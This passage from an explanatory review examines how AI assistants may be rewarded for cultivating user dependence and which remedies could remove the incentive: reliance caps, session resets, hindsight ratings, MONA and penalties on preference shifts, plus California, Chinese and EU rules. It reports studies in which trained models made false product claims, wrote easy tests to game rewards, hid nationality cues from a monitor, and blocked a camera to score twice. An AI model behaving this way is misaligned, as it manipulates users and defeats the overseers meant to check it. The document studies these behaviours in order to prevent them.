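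Addiction is no easier to establish. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, although some researchers apply the psychiatric criteria for other behavioural addictions. The questionnaires used to measure it are another weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that researchers either adapt them from scales for social media or smartphones or write their own, and that some questionnaires may not distinguish emotional from practical dependence. A programmer who would work more slowly without an assistant and a person who would miss its company could then get the same score.

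Some people describe themselves as addicted to AI chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, sorted such accounts into escapist role-play, simulated companionship and endless chains of questions. These accounts show what the problem is like for those who have it, but not how common it is.

Oberman's model requires only slightly more reliance and approval from users, not clinical addiction. The critics' objection is therefore a stronger argument against claims of severe harm than against the existence of the incentive, which depends on quantities that a diagnosis would not measure.

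### What is known of η, δ and α

The fading rate δ has the best evidence, though it comes from social media rather than advice. Losing 70 per cent of the habit in three weeks is a loss of 5.6 per cent a day. The effect on use faded more slowly, from 19 minutes to 12 in three weeks, or 2.2 per cent a day, because continued use rebuilds the habit. Which rate is the better guide for an assistant depends on whether ordinary use also rebuilds reliance, and Oberman's model assumes that it doesn't.

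We have only hints about η, the rate at which reliance builds. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how far they acted on the chatbot's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it. In the first week, those assigned to personal topics scored 7.2 points higher than those assigned to politics. By the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points, an increase of 2.9 points over 15 conversations. If we treat the score as the share of decisions that follow the system, with about half the scale left, each conversation added roughly 0.4 per cent of the remainder. This is a generous reading of a questionnaire, and the difference came from the topic, not from anything the chatbot did to cultivate reliance.

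Even so, much is still open. In Oberman's model, a patient assistant cultivates reliance only if the fading rate, δ, is below αη/c. With η = 0.004, one conversation a day, and the slow example's invented values of α = 1 and c = 0.1, that limit is 4 per cent a day. If the fading rate is 2.2 per cent, cultivating reliance is worthwhile for an assistant with a horizon of more than about 57 days, but at 5.6 per cent it is not worthwhile over any horizon.

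A test of behaviour would be better than a questionnaire. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised models, participants face such a test after their fifth session. The AI makes impossible suggestions, which participants can accept even though they believe their bonus partly depends on giving plausible ones. Researchers can use a single test at the end to compare versions of an assistant, but not to measure how fast reliance grew.

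None of these studies measured α, the extra approval that a more reliant user gives to the same reply. Kirk and colleagues' results even raise doubts about whether it is positive. Reliance grew with personal topics relative to political ones while ratings of helpfulness fell, although people may have rated the chatbot lower because the novelty had worn off. If the reward signal were return visits instead of ratings, α might well be positive, since the people who were saddest when conversations ended were also the keenest to seek AI companionship again. To measure α, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of users more reliant and then ask all users to rate identical replies.

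Unlike the smartphone experiment, the chatbot studies also did not test foresight by asking people to predict their later use and then checking those predictions. After ten years of scrolling, people may know that habit well but still have little idea how a year of asking an assistant for advice will affect them.

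## What would remove the incentive

Users are unlikely to make their own dependence unprofitable for the system if they don't foresee it, or if they foresee it and carry on. A remedy that doesn't rely on their foresight has to change another part of the models. It could reduce how much the system gains from dependence, shorten the time it has to benefit, replace the signal it maximizes, or make it easier for users to leave.

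### A cap on reliance

Oberman proves that a company can't limit the eventual loss by testing an assistant before launch and certifying it as safe if people follow almost none of its advice. This kind of check compares each message's effect with the user's reliance at that moment. In the model, no message's effect can exceed that reliance, so every message passes, even as the messages raise reliance. In the slow-cultivation example with γ = 0.95, reliance climbs from 0 to 0.47 while the assistant keeps passing.

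A cap limits reliance to at most ε̄, and nothing in the conversation can raise that limit. For example, a homework assistant might refuse to help with more than one exercise in five (ε̄ = 0.2). The user in Oberman's smallest example loses ε per round, so this cap would cut the eventual loss per round from 0.47 to 0.2.

The cap would reduce the number of cultivating messages from 64 to 22, but it would not remove the incentive to send them. The first message would still lose 0.1 in approval and gain 0.19. At γ = 0.95, each unit of reliance adds 0.95/0.05 = 19 to later approval, so a message is worth sending if it raises reliance by more than 0.1/19 = 0.0053. To remove the incentive, the cap would have to be below this threshold, which is about one exercise in 190.

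A much looser cap could still prevent exploitation. In the earlier example that combined cultivation with the exit threshold, a firm with γ = 0.95 gained by exploiting users once their reliance passed 0.74, because so few would leave. A cap of 0.7 would keep every user below that point.

Oberman's general guarantee is weaker than the small example suggests. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, a cap of ε̄ limits the discounted loss to ε̄/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because advice can divert the user in every round, and the other because a single diversion can spoil all later rounds. At γ = 0.95, the user can lose at most 20, and the bound reaches 20 at a cap of 0.05, so any looser cap guarantees nothing in general.

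A cap also does not undo harm that has already happened. Suppose an assistant advises a student every night to give up mathematics for good, and the student has a 5 per cent chance of following the advice each time. The chance that the student is still studying mathematics is 49 per cent after 14 nights and 5 per cent after 60.

The cap also blocks good advice. A driver who picks the fastest route on 60 per cent of trips could raise that to 90 per cent by always following a navigation app that is right 90 per cent of the time. With a cap of 0.2, the figure would be only 66 per cent.

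### A reset every τ rounds

Instead of limiting reliance, a reset limits how long the assistant can profit from it. Suppose reliance returns to zero every τ rounds and doesn't fade in between. A cultivating message in the first round costs c and raises approval by αη in each of the τ−1 rounds before the next reset. It breaks even when

αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)) = c.

The sum in brackets equals γ(1−γ^(τ−1))/(1−γ), so the condition becomes

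γ^(τ−1) = 1 − c(1−γ)/(αηγ).

The right-hand side is ε̂, the level of reliance at which cultivation stops when there are no resets. Taking logarithms gives the payback time:

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ.

In the slow example with γ = 0.95, ε̂ is 0.474 and the payback time is 1 + 0.747/0.0513 = 15.6 rounds. This explains the earlier result that the assistant cultivates in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones. Later messages have less time and less headroom, so if cultivating with the first message doesn't recover its initial loss, cultivating with a later one won't either.

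The table extends the example to other session lengths.

| Reset every | Cultivating messages per session | Reliance before the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0 |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 0.11 |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 0.42 |
| Never | 64 | 0.47 |

Going one round over the limit therefore does little damage, and a reset that comes somewhat too late still keeps reliance low.

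A more patient firm needs fewer rounds to recover the engagement it loses at first by cultivating, but never fewer than 1 + c/(αη), which is 11 rounds here. A reset every 11 rounds therefore removes the incentive for any γ below 1. A regulator could set that interval without knowing how patient the firm is, but would need to know c/(αη), which nobody has measured. In the faster example, with η = 0.1, the reset would have to happen every two rounds. If users prefer the cultivating message from the start, so that c is negative, no interval is short enough to remove the incentive. The trials of warm chatbots suggest that this may be common.

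A more basic difficulty is that a company cannot wipe its user's memory along with its product's. If some reliance survives each reset, and the assistant counts rewards from later sessions, the first message continues to bring it rewards after the reset. At γ = 0.95, 15-round sessions stop being safe once about 5 per cent of reliance survives, and 11-round sessions once about 38 per cent does. The smartphone experiment implied that a social media habit loses 5.6 per cent of its strength in a day. If reliance on an assistant fades at a similar rate, wiping the chat history overnight would leave most of that reliance intact.

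Oberman notes that resets also discard useful memory and continuity, such as an assistant's record of which equations a student finds hard. Resets don't restore lost skills either. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots, warns that people who have come to defer to a robot may abruptly lose capability or confidence when someone withdraws it, and argues that designers should plan for rebuilding independence.

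If the assistant stops counting rewards at each reset, very short sessions discourage teaching as well. By the same method, the homework lesson, which lowers reward by 2 at first and then adds 0.5 a night, takes 5.6 rounds to break even at γ = 0.95. Sessions of 6 to 15 rounds would be long enough for the lesson to break even but too short for slow cultivation to do so.

### Rating advice after its consequences

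Caps and resets do not change the reward signal. Another approach is to collect the rating later, when the user knows how the advice turned out. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may be delighted to hear that a cheap one has it, then furious when it arrives and does not. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation is rewarded for the false claim, because the shopper gives the rating before the television arrives.

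In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a difference between foresight and hindsight. A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. In their method, a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome before the rating is given. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated outcome of a given purchase, so the assistant gains nothing by making them more optimistic.

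Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger Llama model played the user and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping test, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the value of users' purchases fell below zero, but training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and value.

They then tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people. True utility in the table is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

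| Assistant trained on | Rating before seeing the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A firm that switched would therefore lose very little immediate approval, but a test based on immediate ratings would also give it no reason to switch.

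The study is good evidence about false claims that a buyer can check within minutes. Dependence is harder to simulate. If a simulator showed a student who wanted homework help the next day's finished worksheet, it would favour giving the answer. Showing the June exam would favour teaching, but only if the simulator correctly predicted how much the student had learned. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback on well-being becomes sparser and noisier over longer horizons, so training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Simulation makes the feedback plentiful again, but training then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

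Rating in hindsight also works only if the person giving the rating still wants the same things as before. That fails for Bob, who approves of the conspiracy videos once they have converted him.

Two newer methods use information that arrives shortly after a reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method compares how likely the model was to write each word with how likely it would have been with the complaint in its input, and trains on the difference. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) continues a line of reasoning until someone can check the result, then reassesses the earlier steps. Neither a complaint nor a checkable answer is likely to reveal a dependence that took months to form.

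### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method that trains a system to maximize only the reward for its current action (γ = 0). That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves of in advance.

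In the homework example, giving the answer earns 8 and teaching earns 6. An overseer who expects the lesson to be worth another 4.5 adds that to the reward, so the assistant teaches. A cultivating message loses 0.1 immediately and its later gains aren't counted, so the assistant has no reason to send it unless the overseer approves of it by mistake. With discounting alone, γ had to be between 0.8 and 0.909 for the assistant to teach without slow cultivation. Here the overseer chooses which later benefits count, so developers don't have to find a safe range.

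Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the nationality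 made no difference to the decisions.

The third was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyses the published data and shows that agents with ordinary training did this 91.5 per cent of the time, while those trained with MONA never did.

The method has no effect on harmful behavior that earns its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say, for example, that it can't fix flattery that users reward immediately. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

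They also object to feedback based on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval was based on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it made the decision. The hidden signals returned because the fixed copy picked them up too. The same thing could happen with reliance. If an overseer used the student's total ratings over the next 20 nights as the approval for tonight's message, a cultivating message would gain about 0.2 and lose 0.1, so even a completely myopic assistant would send it.

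So hindsight ratings and MONA each remove an incentive that the other leaves in place. The sign of c largely determines which matters more for dependence. If users dislike cultivating messages at first, the danger comes from planning, and MONA removes the incentive to plan. If they like such messages from the start, even a myopic system has an incentive to send them, so the signal itself has to change. The evidence on warmth and flattery suggests that the second case applies, at least in personal conversations.

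MONA's main practical problem is the overseer. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the ideal overseer. The training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and an agent that achieves almost nothing has little chance to cheat. For recommenders, Heath says the central difficulty is building approval that reflects "genuine user value" rather than engagement.

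A firm could also undo the protection after training by choosing among several MONA-trained versions based on how many users returned after a month. This selection would reintroduce the long-horizon optimization that training had removed.

### Penalties for changing the user

A third approach to training measures how much the system changes people and subtracts a penalty. In Oberman's model, the simplest version deducts κ from the reward for each unit of reliance in each round. The gain from reliance falls from α to α−κ, and without fading the patience threshold becomes

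γ* = c/((α−κ)η + c).

In the slow example, a penalty of half the gain (κ = 0.5) raises the threshold from 0.909 to 0.952, and a penalty of nine-tenths raises it to 0.990. Only a penalty that cancels the whole gain removes the incentive however patient the assistant is. That penalty would also discourage reliance that serves the user well, unless the developer could distinguish it from reliance that does not.

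The best-developed proposal, from 2022, concerns preferences, not reliance. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trains a model on past records of what people saw and chose, then uses it to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. It judges whether a change is acceptable by comparing the predicted preferences with ones it treats as safe, such as those the user started with or those the user would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

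The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores for the same recommendations. One score is based on the user's current preferences, one on their initial preferences, and one on the preferences they would have under random recommendations. The table shows results for 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
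|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 per cent. A longer horizon lowered the sum without the penalty and raised it with the penalty, which supports the view that the signal matters more than the length of the horizon. But the penalized systems were trained to maximize this sum, so their high scores show that the training worked, not that users would be better off. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by changing them.

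Suppose the original Bob would value every conspiracy video at −100. Over n showings, the total is 100(n−2) under his changing preferences and −100n under his original ones. These sum to −200 for every n, so the penalty makes converting him not worthwhile over any horizon. But Diana's rewards are the same, so the penalty would also stop her AI trainer from helping her.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that this kind of influence is unavoidable and sometimes desirable, since schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want. They propose governing how preferences develop over time. One test is whether people endorse the changes on reflection. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values. A penalty that ignored this distinction would treat a change in musical taste the same as a change in political outlook.

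A more recent attempt penalizes dependence directly. In *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026), a small language model drafts five replies to someone seeking support. Other models score each draft on how much it supports the person's autonomy, encourages dependence, applies pressure and offers support. The system then sends the draft with the best weighted total.

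The average total rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but the dependence score fell only from 2.33 to 2.30. About four-fifths of the improvement came from replies that applied less pressure. The test conversations were artificial, and when one person compared replies in 24 examples, they preferred the new system's in 14. The scores also cover only single replies, and nobody followed users to see whether their reliance grew. A message that looks harmless each time can still build reliance over many nights.

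### Laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

A firm that adopts one of these remedies alone may lose users to rivals that don't, which is one reason for legislators to step in. As first introduced, California's Senate Bill 243 targeted the incentive itself by requiring operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The governor signed the bill without that requirement in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

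The enacted law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break can end a session that the user's reflective self no longer wants. But a reminder every three hours does nothing for a student who uses a chatbot for 40 minutes a night, and it leaves α, c and γ unchanged. The threat of lawsuits would matter more if it applied to cultivation. If each cultivating message carried an expected penalty equal to the approval it loses, c would double to 0.2 in the slow example. The patience threshold would then rise from 0.909 to 0.952 if reliance never faded. If reliance faded by 5 per cent a round, the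 threshold would reach 1, and no assistant that discounts the future would cultivate.

China's internet regulator went further in draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The measures would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. They would also require providers to recognize signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave companionship services easily.

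The ban on design goals would cover a firm that set out to make users dependent, but it would be harder to apply to one that merely released whichever version brought the most people back.

Making it easier to leave could have a larger effect. In the earlier example, the firm with γ = 0.95 would stop exploiting dependent users if the share who left after each round of bad treatment rose from 2 to 2.7 per cent. A duty to make leaving easier would help less if people stayed out of habit rather than because the service obstructed them.

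Requiring firms to recognize dependent users carries more risk, because the same firm could single these users out only because it knew who they were. A rule that makes firms identify dependent users therefore also needs to restrict what firms do with the information.

European regulators have focused on the design of feeds. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. The Commission suggested changes such as switching off infinite scroll after a time and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok can contest the finding, which is not a final ruling.

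These changes would lower moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model and addictiveness in Ichihashi and Kim's. A rule that binds every large platform also removes each one's fear of losing users' time to a more addictive rival. How a platform implements the rule could matter as much as the rule itself. Fewer than 1 per cent of people hid like counts when Meta made it optional, so a break that users must switch on would probably reach few of them.

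The closest experimental evidence on limits is the smartphone study, but its participants chose their own limits, so a compulsory pop-up might reduce use by less. Reduced use wouldn't by itself show that a law had worked. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends measuring changes in use separately from outcomes such as satisfaction with human relationships, and deciding beforehand what would count as harm. For a rule on homework assistants, that would mean testing how students perform without AI before the rule took effect and again a year later, and comparing them with similar students the rule didn't cover.
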